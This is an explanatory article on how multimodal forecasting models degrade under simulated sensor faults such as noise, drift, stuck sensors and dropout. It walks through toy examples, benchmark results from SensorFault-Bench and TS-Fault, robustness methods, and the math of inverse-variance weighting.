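# How multimodal forecasting models handle corrupted sensor inputs, and whether they learn to discount noisy ones

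## Forecasting from several sensors, and the faults that corrupt them

Multimodal forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from past measurements of several kinds, called modalities. A weather model may combine temperature, humidity and wind speed, and an air-quality model may add the concentrations of several pollutants. One modality may contain many channels, each a single recorded series such as the readings of one thermometer. Adding modalities often improves a forecast, but it also makes the forecast depend on more instruments, which can wear out, lose their calibration, run low on battery or disconnect from the network.

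The frequency of sensor faults varies widely. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan searched four sets of readings from real sensor networks for faults. They found them in fewer than 0.01% of samples in a six-month record and close to 20% in a three-month record. In one example, a chlorophyll sensor in a lake began reporting four to five times the actual concentration, which they traced to a fault in the board that converts the sensor's voltage into numbers.

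Here, a sensor fault means an error in what the instrument records. The physical process is unaffected, so the correct forecast stays the same. A model with several modalities could respond by relying less on the faulty one and more on the rest. Low error under faults does not prove that it does so, because a model that already made little use of the faulty input would also have low error.

### The forecasting task

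In a made-up example, a model at noon has six hourly readings, from 7 a.m. to 12, from each of three instruments: a thermometer, a humidity sensor and a wind gauge. It must forecast the temperature for each hour from 1 to 6 p.m. The eighteen readings are the input window, the six hours ahead are the horizon, and the temperature is the target. *OmniField* (Valencia, Balasooriya and colleagues, 2025) forecasts from the same three modalities up to six hours ahead, but it uses readings from hundreds of locations at a single moment instead of a window from one place. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with a more typical window, which uses 96 hourly readings on 12 channels in Beijing to forecast fine-particle pollution over the next six hours.

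The usual measure of a forecast is its mean squared error (MSE). With y(h) for the true value h hours ahead, f(h) for the forecast and H for the number of hours forecast,

MSE = (1/H) × the sum over h of (f(h) − y(h))².

When there are several target channels, the average runs over those too. Suppose the thermometer read 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 and 21 °C during the morning, and the afternoon turns out to be 22, 22, 22, 22, 19 and 17 °C. A crude forecaster repeats the last reading, 21 °C, six times. Its errors are −1, −1, −1, −1, 2 and 4, the squares sum to 24, and the MSE is 4. The four-degree error contributes two thirds of that sum because squaring gives large errors more weight. The square root of the MSE, or RMSE, is 2 °C and has the advantage of being in degrees.

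This figure is the clean error, the error on uncorrupted inputs. Dividing the error with corrupted inputs by the clean error gives the degradation ratio, where 1 means no loss. The ratio depends on the error measure. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high all morning, the last-value forecast becomes 24 °C and the MSE rises to 15. The degradation ratio is then 3.75 with MSE but only about 1.9 with RMSE, for the same forecasts. Windmann and colleagues use MSE. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses RMSE and covers a different task, virtual sensing, which means estimating a present quantity that is hard to measure directly, such as heart rate from a wrist sensor. Its formulas for faults carry over to forecasting because they describe only the inputs, but its error figures do not carry over.

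### Seven faults on one morning

In the table below, x(t) is what a working thermometer would record in hour t of the morning, and r(t) is what the faulty one records. The last column gives the MSE of the last-value forecast, which is 4 when the readings are clean.

| Fault | Formula | Recorded readings (°C) | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r(t) = x(t) | 12, 13, 15, 18, 20, 21 | 4 |
| Random noise | r(t) = x(t) + ε(t), with ε(t) drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 2 | 13, 11, 18, 17, 20, 18 | 11 |
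| Spike | r(t) = x(t) + 15 at t = 4 only | 12, 13, 15, 33, 20, 21 | 4 |
| Drift, constant | r(t) = x(t) + 3 | 15, 16, 18, 21, 23, 24 | 15 |
| Drift, growing | r(t) = x(t) + (t − 1) | 12, 14, 17, 21, 24, 26 | 32.3 |
| Lost amplitude | r(t) = 16 + 0.5 × (x(t) − 16) | 14, 14.5, 15.5, 17, 18, 18.5 | 8.6 |
| Stuck value | r(t) = x(3) for t > 3 | 12, 13, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 36 |
| Sensor dropout | no r(t) for t > 3 | 12, 13, 15, –, –, – | depends on the filler |
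| Mistimed readings | r(t) = x(1 + (t − 1)/2) | 12, 12.5, 13, 14, 15, 16.5 | 21.3 |

The ranking in the last column is specific to one afternoon and to a forecaster that uses only the noon value. The spike at 10 a.m. does no harm because the forecaster doesn't use that reading. If the spike were at noon, the MSE would be 239. So even in this toy case, a degradation ratio of 1 does not show whether a model has recognised a bad reading.

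Papers use different names for the same fault. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on detecting faulty sensors in smart homes, reserves "outlier" for one isolated bad reading and "spike" for a run of readings that changes far too steeply. Windmann and colleagues use "spike" for a single bad reading, as in the table.

"Drift" is used even less consistently. Brandt and colleagues distinguish a constant bias from an error that grows across the window, and call only the second drift. Windmann and colleagues call a constant offset Drift. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), a survey, defines drift as change over time in a sensor's offset and its gain, the factor by which the sensor multiplies the true value. Both usages are defensible, because a forecaster cares about how fast the error grows relative to the window. The survey cites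 electrochemical sensors whose gain drifts by at most 5% a year. That is at most about 0.05% over a 96-hour window, so the accumulated error is nearly constant within any one window. Here, "drift" covers both constant offsets and growing errors.

Windmann and colleagues simulate lost amplitude by standardising each channel (subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation) and then multiplying by a factor below 1. The readings therefore shrink toward the training average (16 °C in the table), not toward zero, so warm hours look cooler and cool hours look warmer. Saturation is a related fault in which the sensor reports every value above its maximum as that maximum. A thermometer that tops out at 18 °C would give 12, 13, 15, 18, 18, 18.

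A stuck sensor may freeze at its last good reading, as in the table, or jump to some other constant. Sharma and colleagues describe the second kind, in which the constant is far above or below the normal range. The frozen reading is harder to spot because 15 °C is an ordinary temperature.

Mistimed readings come from clocks that run at the wrong rate and from records that arrive late. The table shows a temperature record stretched to twice its proper length, with values between the hours filled in by linear interpolation. Every value is a temperature the air really had, or close to one, but at noon the record gives the temperature from about 9:30, alongside humidity and wind readings from noon. Compression has the opposite effect, so the record ends early, and Windmann and colleagues repeat its final value to fill the remaining time.

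### Missing readings and wrong readings

Sensor dropout differs from the other faults because people can tell that it has happened. Borhani and colleagues distinguish fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from non-fail-stop faults, in which it keeps sending incorrect data. When the weather gauge at Kahului Airport in Hawaii broke, according to The Maui News' *Weather gauge working* (2019), the National Weather Service knew it had no data for those two days and so could not confirm how warm the weekend had been.

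Mass (2018) argued in a blog post that the thermometer at Seattle-Tacoma Airport was reading too warm, and compared its daily highs with those of a station very close by. MyNorthwest, a Seattle news site, reported that Mass suspected a broken fan, but also quoted a television meteorologist as saying that a technician had inspected the sensor and everything seemed to be fine. The readings were all believable temperatures. People with access to the instrument and its neighbours disagreed about whether it was faulty, and a forecasting model would have only the readings to judge by.

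When a reading is missing, the data pipeline can pass the model a presence mask, a set of flags showing which modalities arrived. In OmniField, the mask sets an absent modality's features to zero and keeps them out of later calculations. Many forecasting models can't take a mask and need a number in every slot, so the pipeline replaces a known gap with a wrong reading. Repeating the last valid reading turns the dropout row of the table into 12, 13, 15, 15, 15, 15, the same values as the stuck sensor. Filling with the training average gives 12, 13, 15, 16, 16, 16 and an MSE of 25.7 instead of 36.

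Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, measured how such fillers affect road traffic forecasts based on hundreds of detectors. Their baseline model converts each detector's window into a vector, pools the vectors into one shared summary, and uses that summary in the forecast for every detector. A dead detector's filler enters the pool as if it were a reading, so it damages forecasts for working detectors. On one highway network, when every detector was reporting, pooling gave an error 42.9% lower than forecasting each detector from its own history. With half the detectors dead, pooling was 7.4% worse than using each detector's own history. Shabanpour and colleagues scored only detectors that never failed, so the whole loss came from other detectors' fillers. The monitoring system knew which detectors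 were dead, but the baseline model had no way to use that information.

Windmann and colleagues point out that a mask would mark a gap but not a stuck sensor, which keeps sending plausible values and would need a separate fault detector to flag it. Wrong readings have to be detected from the readings themselves, and some faults are easier to detect than others. A jump from 15 to 33 °C and back is visible in the temperature series alone, but a constant offset is not. Sharma and colleagues note that a thermometer with such an offset still shows the normal daily rise and fall, and they call detecting calibration errors an open problem when there are neither true values nor a model of what the sensor should read. Other channels can supply that model. For example, relative humidity normally falls as air warms, so if it falls steadily through a sunny morning while the thermometer stays at 15 °C,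 the two records are inconsistent.

### Input faults, real weather and faulty targets

Suppose the noon temperature reading drops from 21 to 14 °C. The afternoon forecast should drop too if a cold front has arrived, but it should not change if the thermometer has failed. A model that learned to distrust every surprising reading would therefore do badly on days when the weather changes suddenly, which is when a forecast is most useful.

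Weather services face this problem daily. met.no's *NORDKLIM*, a document on quality control in the Nordic countries, divides automatic checks into those that use data from one station and those that compare several. The single-station checks test whether a value is in range, whether it has changed too much since the previous one, and whether the station's readings are consistent with each other. A front should also show up in the wind and at nearby stations, whereas a broken thermometer affects only its own readings unless the cause is shared. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage corrupted every temperature channel at once, a whole modality in the terms used here. Agreement among those channels would not have shown that the readings were correct.

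Windmann and colleagues isolate the effect of an input fault by corrupting the recorded input window and leaving the recorded future unchanged. They score the clean and corrupted forecasts against the same target, so any difference in error comes from the fault. They exclude real changes in the process, such as a cold front, because these would also change the later values, and the record doesn't contain those changed values.

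They also exclude faults in the sensor that supplies the target, because these faults affect both the inputs and the values used to score the forecast. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high all day, a model that copied the offset forward would look accurate, while one that recovered the true temperature would appear to be wrong by 3 °C every hour. The measured error therefore cannot show whether the model handled the fault well.

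### What it means to route around a modality

Valencia and colleagues write that a model should ideally "route information through cleaner channels and suppress noisy ones". Testing for this requires a behavioural definition. A model routes around a modality if, when that modality is corrupted, the model relies less on it and relies on the other inputs instead, then uses it again when it is clean. Reliance is how far the forecast moves when a modality's readings change and everything else stays the same.

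Suppose that adding ten points to every humidity reading lowers the 6 p.m. forecast by 1 °C while the humidity sensor is sound. If the sensor becomes noisy, the same ten points might lower the forecast by only 0.1 °C in a model that routes around it, while changes in the temperature and wind readings affect the forecast more than before. After a repair, the effect of the ten points returns to 1 °C. The stronger response to temperature and wind matters because a model could also reduce its reliance on humidity by simply forecasting the seasonal average temperature, without using the other sensors more.

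A model that always ignores humidity fails the test, since the ten points never change its forecast. Its degradation ratio under humidity faults is still a perfect 1. Ignoring humidity raises its clean error only if humidity carried useful information that the other inputs lacked.

Averaging is easier to mistake for routing. A model that takes the mean of the six humidity readings cuts independent random noise by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, so it may lose little accuracy when the sensor becomes noisy. But a ten-point change in humidity still moves its forecast by the full 1 °C before, during and after the fault, so its reliance on humidity has not changed. A constant offset reveals the difference, because if all six readings are ten points too high, their mean is also ten points too high.

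## Injecting faults to measure how forecasts degrade

Measuring how much a sensor fault harms a forecast requires knowing when the sensor was faulty, and sensor records rarely include that information. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) studies fault detection, not forecasting, in temperature and soil-moisture sensors. Nobody knew which of the real readings were wrong, so the researchers added their own faults to find out how many their algorithms missed. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023), which detects faults by comparing readings with forecasts, uses synthetic faults because some real ones are too difficult or expensive to create in a laboratory.

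Another advantage of injecting faults in forecasting is that the clean version of the same input still exists. Windmann and colleagues built their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, on such pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. All of its experiments involve forecasting.

### One run of the benchmark

SensorFault-Bench has four tasks, each with 96 hours of input. Two have a single target, forecast six hours ahead. One of these is the Beijing pollution task described earlier, and the other is to forecast the power output of one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm from 65 channels. In the remaining two tasks, ETTh1 and Traffic, every input channel is also a target, and the forecast covers the next 96 hours. ETTh1 has seven channels from an electricity transformer. Traffic has 862 channels from road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, which record the fraction of time that vehicles occupy a lane.

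The benchmark compares five models trained on each task with two that need no such training. Of the trained models, DLinear is linear, GRU is a recurrent network that reads the window one step at a time, ModernTCN is convolutional, TSMixer uses fully connected layers, and PatchTST is a transformer that reads the series in short segments. The other two are a seasonal naive forecaster, which repeats the most recent reading or the most recent day of readings, and Chronos-2, a large model pretrained on other time series.

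Windmann and colleagues split each record in time order, with 60% for training, 20% for choosing among trained models and 20% for testing. For each kind of model, they train up to 40 versions with different settings and keep the one with the lowest error on clean data. They do not use faulty data to make this choice, because an operator would not know in advance which fault will occur.

They then draw 10,000 windows from the test data and run the chosen model on each window's clean input. For each of eight fault scenarios, they draw a severity at random between 0 and 1, corrupt a copy of the input accordingly, and run the same model again. They compare both forecasts with the same recorded future values.

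The fault can affect the target channel's own past readings. In the Beijing task, for example, the particle sensor's last 96 hours may be noisy while the six hours to forecast remain as recorded. This resembles a fault that ends when the forecast is made. The benchmark excludes faults that continue into the target hours.

### Eight faults on one severity scale

Windmann and colleagues standardise every channel before corrupting it, so "1 SD" below means one standard deviation of that channel's training data. Each quantity changes linearly with severity between the two end points.

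| Scenario | Channels affected | Part of the window | Severity 0 | Severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (constant offset) | up to half | all of it | no offset | +0.75 SD |
| Attenuation (lost amplitude) | up to half | all of it | factor 1 | factor 0.25 |
| Noise | up to half | all of it | none | random errors of 1 SD |
| Spike | up to half | one reading per channel | none | +7.5 SD |
| TimeStretch | up to half | 48 hours | normal speed | stretched 5 times |
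| TimeCompress | up to half | 48 hours | normal speed | compressed 10 times |
| StuckSensor | up to half | a separate stretch per channel | none | everything after the first reading |
| MissingData | all | the same gap in every channel | none | about half the window |

In the first seven scenarios, severity also sets how many channels are faulty. If m channels are eligible, the number affected at any severity s above 0 is

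k(s) = 1 + ⌊s × (⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The Beijing task has 11 eligible channels, because its twelfth is a code for wind direction. A severity of 0.1 therefore corrupts one channel, 0.5 corrupts three and 1 corrupts six. A severity of 0.5 under Noise means three noisy channels with errors of half a standard deviation each.

This common scale makes tasks comparable, but faults of equal severity can differ in physical size. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 10 °C over the year, full drift adds 7.5 °C and a full spike adds 75 °C. For a cellar thermometer with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the same settings add 0.75 °C and 7.5 °C. In *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, a short fault instead adds a fixed fraction of the reading. With a fraction of 0.5, a reading of 20 °C becomes 30 °C, but a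 reading of 0 °C does not change.

Windmann and colleagues drew on published fault sizes for some of the end points. For example, they cite aerospace work in which faulty sensors scaled their signal by factors of 0.3 to 0.7, and they let attenuation go slightly further, to 0.25. They describe the upper ends as deliberately strong stress settings. The end points for the timing faults do not come from measured rates of stretching or compression.

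### The degradation ratio and the error behind it

For each scenario, Windmann and colleagues average the squared error over all 10,000 corrupted windows, which covers the full range of severities, and divide by the average clean error. The result is the degradation ratio for that scenario. A model's worst-scenario score is the largest of its eight ratios, and its worst-scenario error is the corresponding MSE:

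worst-scenario score = worst-scenario error / clean error.

Both numbers come from the same scenario, because a model's clean error is the same in all eight scenarios. But the worst scenario can differ between models, so two models' worst-scenario errors may come from different faults.

On Traffic, the seasonal naive forecaster fills the 96-hour horizon by repeating the last 24 hours four times. Its worst scenario is MissingData, in which the pipeline fills each gap by repeating the last valid reading. If a gap starts at 3 a.m. and covers the last 24 hours of the window, those hours become a flat line at the 3 a.m. level, and the forecaster predicts nearly empty roads for four days. Most gaps do less harm, but the average error across all of them still rises from 1.270 on clean data to 1.537. The worst-scenario score is 1.537 / 1.270 = 1.21.

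PatchTST has a clean error of 0.453 on the same task and 0.759 under its worst fault, which is also MissingData. Its error under the fault is half the naive forecaster's, but its ratio of 1.68 makes it look much more fragile. The absolute increases are similar, 0.306 for PatchTST and 0.267 for the naive forecaster, so the ratios differ mostly because PatchTST's clean error is lower. GRU on ETTh1 is a more extreme case. Its ratio of 1.06 is the lowest of any model on that task, but its clean error of 0.664 is higher than the worst-scenario error of each of the other four trained models.

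The naive forecaster also helps show what contributes to a ratio. On the two single-target tasks, it only repeats the last reading of the target channel. Random noise with standard deviation s on that reading raises the forecast's expected squared error by s². On the Beijing task, the target has a k(s)/11 chance of being among the k(s) corrupted channels. Averaging s² × k(s)/11 over severities from 0 to 1 gives 0.127, so the error should rise from 0.353 to about 0.480. The error measured in the benchmark was 0.477. For the wind turbine, the same calculation predicts 0.515, and the measured error was 0.514.

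The ratio of 1.35 on the Beijing task therefore depends partly on which channels happen to be noisy. On average only three of the 11 channels are, so in nearly three quarters of the windows the noise misses the target channel, the only one this forecaster reads. If the noise always fell on that channel, the ratio would be about 1.94, even though the forecaster would rely on the channel just as much.

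### Results on the four tasks

Each cell below gives clean error, then worst-scenario error, then the ratio in brackets.

| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
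| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
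| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On three of the four tasks, the model with the lowest error on clean data does not have the lowest worst-scenario error. ModernTCN is best on clean turbine data, but GRU is best under faults. PatchTST is best on clean ETTh1 and Traffic data, but under faults DLinear is best on ETTh1 and ModernTCN is best on Traffic. On the Beijing task, GRU is best on both measures. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds, and the leaders did not change.

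Some of the reversals depend on how often severe faults occur, which the benchmark does not estimate. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, lowering the average severity from a half to a third, PatchTST regained first place on Traffic. ModernTCN also regained first place on the turbine, by about 0.001. So an operator who expects mostly mild faults would choose a different model for these tasks than one who expects severe faults.

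Selecting on clean data can also hide large differences between versions of the same model. On the Beijing task, PatchTST's worst-scenario score was 1.38 and 1.35 with two seeds and 3.46 with the third, though its clean error barely changed. Windmann and colleagues also examined 14 versions with clean validation error within 3% of the best. The four that combined a wide network with a high learning rate were most vulnerable to spikes and averaged 2.39, while the other ten were most vulnerable to noise and averaged 1.33. Clean error provided no basis for preferring the ten, and the selection rule happened to pick one of the four.

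Chronos-2 does poorly on every task, either in clean error or in its ratio. On the two single-target tasks its ratio is the second lowest, but its clean error is about equal to that of repeating the last reading on one task and higher on the other. On ETTh1 and Traffic it has the largest ratio of any model, in both cases because of stuck sensors. On Traffic, stuck sensors multiply its error by 1.91, while the worst value fault multiplies it by only 1.12. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2, which never trained on these roads, cannot easily distinguish a stuck sensor from a quiet one. They did not test this, but they propose doing so by giving the model an explicit fault flag.

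#### Which faults do the most damage

On the two single-target tasks, noise is most often the worst scenario, followed by attenuation and drift. On ETTh1 and Traffic, where all channels are targets, the worst scenario is always missing data or stuck sensors. The two pairs of tasks also differ in horizon and number of channels, so Windmann and colleagues ran a further experiment on ETTh1, keeping the seven inputs and changing only what the models had to forecast.

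When the models forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead, missing data or stuck sensors did the most damage to all seven models. When they forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, noise or attenuation did the most damage to all seven. At a six-hour horizon, switching targets made the same difference for every model except DLinear, which was most vulnerable to attenuation with either set of targets. Changing the horizon had much less effect on which class of fault was worst.

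A weakness of this experiment is that oil temperature is unusually easy to forecast. At the 96-hour horizon its clean error is between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.66 for all seven channels together. A frozen sensor probably adds little error when the quantity changes slowly, whereas noise of a given size adds as much error to oil temperature as to any other channel. The result may reflect the choice of oil temperature rather than the number of targets. Repeating the test with each of the other six channels as the only target would settle this. Oil temperature also produces the highest ratios in the experiment, from 5.6 to 7.5 at the six-hour horizon, because the clean errors are only about 0.02. The corresponding worst-scenario errors, 0.11 to 0.16, are lower than any in the table above.

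#### Many channels without a comparison of modalities

The models in SensorFault-Bench take many channels, and the Beijing task's inputs are multimodal in the ordinary sense because they mix pollutants with weather. But Windmann and colleagues do not compare ways of combining modalities, and none of their scenarios removes one modality while leaving the others intact. They choose the faulty channels at random, regardless of modality, and MissingData removes data from every channel at once.

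The scores also cannot show whether a model changed how much it relied on each input. On the turbine task, GRU's error rises by no more than 0.022 under any of the eight faults, while noise alone raises the last-value forecaster's error by 0.125. GRU might rely more on the other 64 channels when the power readings become unreliable. It might equally average over many hours, or never have relied much on the latest reading. The benchmark does not include the controls needed to distinguish these explanations.

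### Seven methods for improving robustness

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven ways of making a forecaster more robust. They compared each treated model with an untreated model of the same kind on the same task, so that a method would not look better just because it was tested mostly on strong models.

Four of the methods change what a model trains on or how training scores its errors:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training uses the model's own gradients to find a small change to the input that increases the error as much as possible, and then trains the model on the changed input.
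- Randomized training adds random perturbations to the training inputs.
- Fault augmentation adds simulated sensor faults to them.
- Adaptive robust loss alters how strongly large errors count during training.

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) is a component inside the model that rescales each input window and reverses the rescaling on the forecast. The remaining two methods do not change trained models. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, and randomized smoothing combines one model's forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. Unlike modality dropout, none of the seven methods hides whole modalities during training.

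For fault augmentation, Windmann and colleagues used seven kinds of fault that differ from those in the test, so that a model could not do well just by recognising the test faults. Some training faults are offsets that grow across the window, whereas the test offsets are constant. Others are gains that enlarge the signal up to twofold, whereas the test gains shrink it. The training faults also include cutting off extreme values and losing readings in short bursts. If a model does better after this training, it has learned something that also helps with faults it has not seen.

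The table gives the average change in worst-scenario score. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |
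| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomized smoothing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |

PGD adversarial training and randomized training help with all three random seeds on the two tasks where noise does the most damage. This makes sense because both methods train the model on inputs with small errors added to the readings. Neither method prepares the model for a long stretch of frozen readings or lowers the ratio on Traffic. PGD lowers the absolute worst-scenario error on Traffic by 0.016, but only because it lowers the clean error by 0.020.

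The ratio can fall even when forecasts get worse both with and without faults. Randomized training lowered TSMixer's ratio on the Beijing task by 0.038, but it raised the clean error by 0.105 and the worst-scenario error by 0.103. The ratio fell because the clean error rose proportionally more than the worst-scenario error.

The evidence that fault augmentation helps is weaker than its row of negative numbers makes it look. On the turbine, the effect changed sign between seeds (−0.019, +0.043 and −0.052). On Traffic, the average ratio improved for every seed, but only because of PatchTST. Without PatchTST, it rises by about 0.01 for every seed. PatchTST was also the trained model with the highest ratio on Traffic, so it had the most to gain. Part of the weakness may come from choosing models by their error on clean data. When Windmann and colleagues chose among treated models by their error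 on corrupted validation data instead, the improvement grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing task and from 0.025 to 0.065 on Traffic.

#### Why normalising each window can backfire

RevIN raised the average ratio on every task with every seed, even though it lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic. RevIN subtracts the window's mean from each channel, divides by the window's standard deviation, and restores both after the model forecasts. This helps when the level of a series changes over the months, because the model only has to learn the shape.

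The morning temperatures from the earlier example, 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 and 21 °C, have a mean of 16.5. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, the mean becomes 19.5. RevIN subtracts the mean, which leaves the same six values with or without the offset, so the model produces the same normalised forecast. The last step then adds back 19.5 instead of 16.5, and every forecast temperature is 3 °C too high. A comparison with humidity might have exposed the offset, but RevIN removes it before the readings reach the model. This removal is useful when the channel is not a target, because the offset then does not affect the forecast.

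If a thermometer sticks at 15 °C and reads 12, 13, 15, 15, 15 and 15 °C, the window's mean falls from 16.5 to 14.2 and its standard deviation from 3.4 to 1.2. When RevIN restores these statistics, the forecast starts too low and varies too little. Windmann and colleagues found that RevIN raised the average ratio under both drift and stuck sensors on all four tasks. They suggest that the altered window statistics may be the cause, but their comparisons do not isolate this effect. When they drew mild faults more often, RevIN's worst-scenario error on ETTh1 was 0.029 below that of the untreated models, so its better accuracy on clean data can outweigh the harm if faults are mild.

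### Where other protocols place the fault

Chauhan and colleagues published an earlier and narrower protocol, variable-subset forecasting, in 2022. As Windmann and colleagues describe it, some of a forecaster's input variables are unavailable at forecast time. This resembles sensor dropout, but the protocol does not cover incorrect readings.

The road-traffic test by Shabanpour and colleagues, described earlier, measures only how missing channels harm forecasts for healthy detectors. On Traffic, SensorFault-Bench also scores forecasts for the faulty detectors' own locations, which the faults harm more directly. SensorFault-Bench fills gaps without telling the model which sensors failed, while Shabanpour and colleagues assume that information is available.

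SensorFault-Bench picks the time of each fault at random, while *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places each fault where it should matter most for the forecast. It scores stretches of the input by whether the series changes its behaviour there, whether a peak or trough of its regular cycle is near, how much the series varies, and how far hiding the stretch moves a reference model's forecast. It tests 21 forecasting models on six energy, electricity-load and weather datasets, and keeps the target clean throughout.

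Two of their four fault types do not change the underlying process. One adds a brief shock and shifts it in time, and the other breaks the usual relationship between channels. These faults had little effect, raising the error by at most 18% for any model. When the forecast simply repeated the last value, the error did not rise, to the nearest percent, which suggests that the faults mostly missed the final reading. A stretch of the input that matters to the reference model may not matter to the model being tested.

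The other two types degraded forecasts severely. In one, the input switches to a new trend and rhythm while blocks of readings go missing around the switch. In the other, an error in one sensor spreads to channels that depend on it. Averaged over all four types, 18 of the 21 models had ratios above 20, and TimesFM, a pretrained model with the second-lowest error on clean data, had a ratio of 555. Two recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, had ratios of only 1.07 and 1.14.

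A switch to a new trend is not obviously a sensor fault, so these figures are hard to interpret. If the trend in the input were real, a good model should follow it, as with the cold front in the earlier example. Zhao and colleagues still score forecasts against the original future values, so a model that responds little to its input scores better than one that follows the new trend. This may explain the recurrent networks' low ratios, since their internal values have fixed limits, which restrict how far even a wildly wrong input can move the forecast.

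Zhao and colleagues also warn about small denominators, and their results include an example. Faults raised N-BEATS's error by 21.1 and FEDformer's by 23.2, but the ratios were 54.6 and 22.6. FEDformer looks more than twice as robust by the ratio, although its error rose slightly more.

### Simulated and recorded faults

All of these results come from simulated faults. Windmann and colleagues inject one fault at a time, so their scores don't measure how forecasts degrade when a sensor both drifts and drops out, or when a power failure shuts off some instruments and disturbs the rest. Their severity scale does not reflect how often faults of each size occur in practice. They state that a low ratio is evidence of robustness only within the tested scenarios, and that the scores cannot certify a system as safe.

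They call for field studies that compare how models rank under simulated and recorded faults. Such a study of forecasting would show whether a model chosen with a benchmark is also the better choice when real instruments fail, but none seems to be available yet. Until then, an operator with a maintenance log can adjust the end points, the share of affected channels and the frequency of each severity in SensorFault-Bench to match a particular system.

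A recorded fault, unlike an injected one, has no clean copy of the same window, so nobody can compute its degradation ratio directly unless a second instrument was measuring the same thing nearby. Some recorded faults are also hard to find. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* reports that a sudden offset showed up clearly in the difference between forecast and reading, but that a slow drift could pass for a natural change in the meter's working conditions. A collection of recorded faults would therefore tend to miss slow drifts unless technicians had checked the instruments against a reference.

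## How much weight a faulty sensor should get

A benchmark can measure how much a fault raises the forecast error, but not how much of that rise a better model could have avoided. For two sensors that measure the same quantity, a short calculation shows the best a model could do.

Suppose thermometers A and B both measure the air temperature. Their errors average zero, are independent of each other, and have variances v_A and v_B. An estimate that gives weight w to A's reading and 1 − w to B's has a mean squared error of

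M(w) = w² × v_A + (1 − w)² × v_B.

There is no cross term because the errors are independent. The derivative, 2w × v_A − 2(1 − w) × v_B, is zero when

w = v_B / (v_A + v_B) = (1/v_A) / (1/v_A + 1/v_B).

Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to one divided by its variance, a rule called inverse-variance weighting. The resulting error, v_A × v_B / (v_A + v_B), is smaller than either variance. If A has variance 1 and B has variance 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the error is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8.

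The table shows what happens when A develops a fault and B stays the same.

| Weights | A healthy | A noisy (variance 9) | A reads 3 °C too high (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.92 | 6.56 |
| A dropped | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best weights for that column | 0.8 | 2.77 | 2.86 |

With the old weights, the noisy thermometer makes the estimate worse than using B alone. It is better to reduce A's weight than to drop A, because a noisy sensor still carries some information. The formula gives A a weight of 4/13, or about 0.31, and B about 0.69, which makes the error 31% lower than with B alone. Even the old weights beat dropping A until A's variance passes 6.

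With the offset, the old weights pass on 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 °C of A's error. Squaring that gives 5.76, and adding the 0.8 from random errors gives a mean squared error of 6.56. The best weight for A is again small but not zero, about 0.29. If the size of the offset were known, subtracting 3 °C from A's readings would work much better, bringing the mean squared error back to 0.8.

Averaging repeated readings reduces noise but not an offset. Suppose the temperature holds steady and each thermometer takes six readings. A noisy A should keep its weight of 0.31, because averaging cuts all the random errors by the same factor. If A has an offset instead, its best weight falls from 0.29 to 0.07. The more readings a forecaster averages, the closer it should come to ignoring a sensor with an uncorrected offset.

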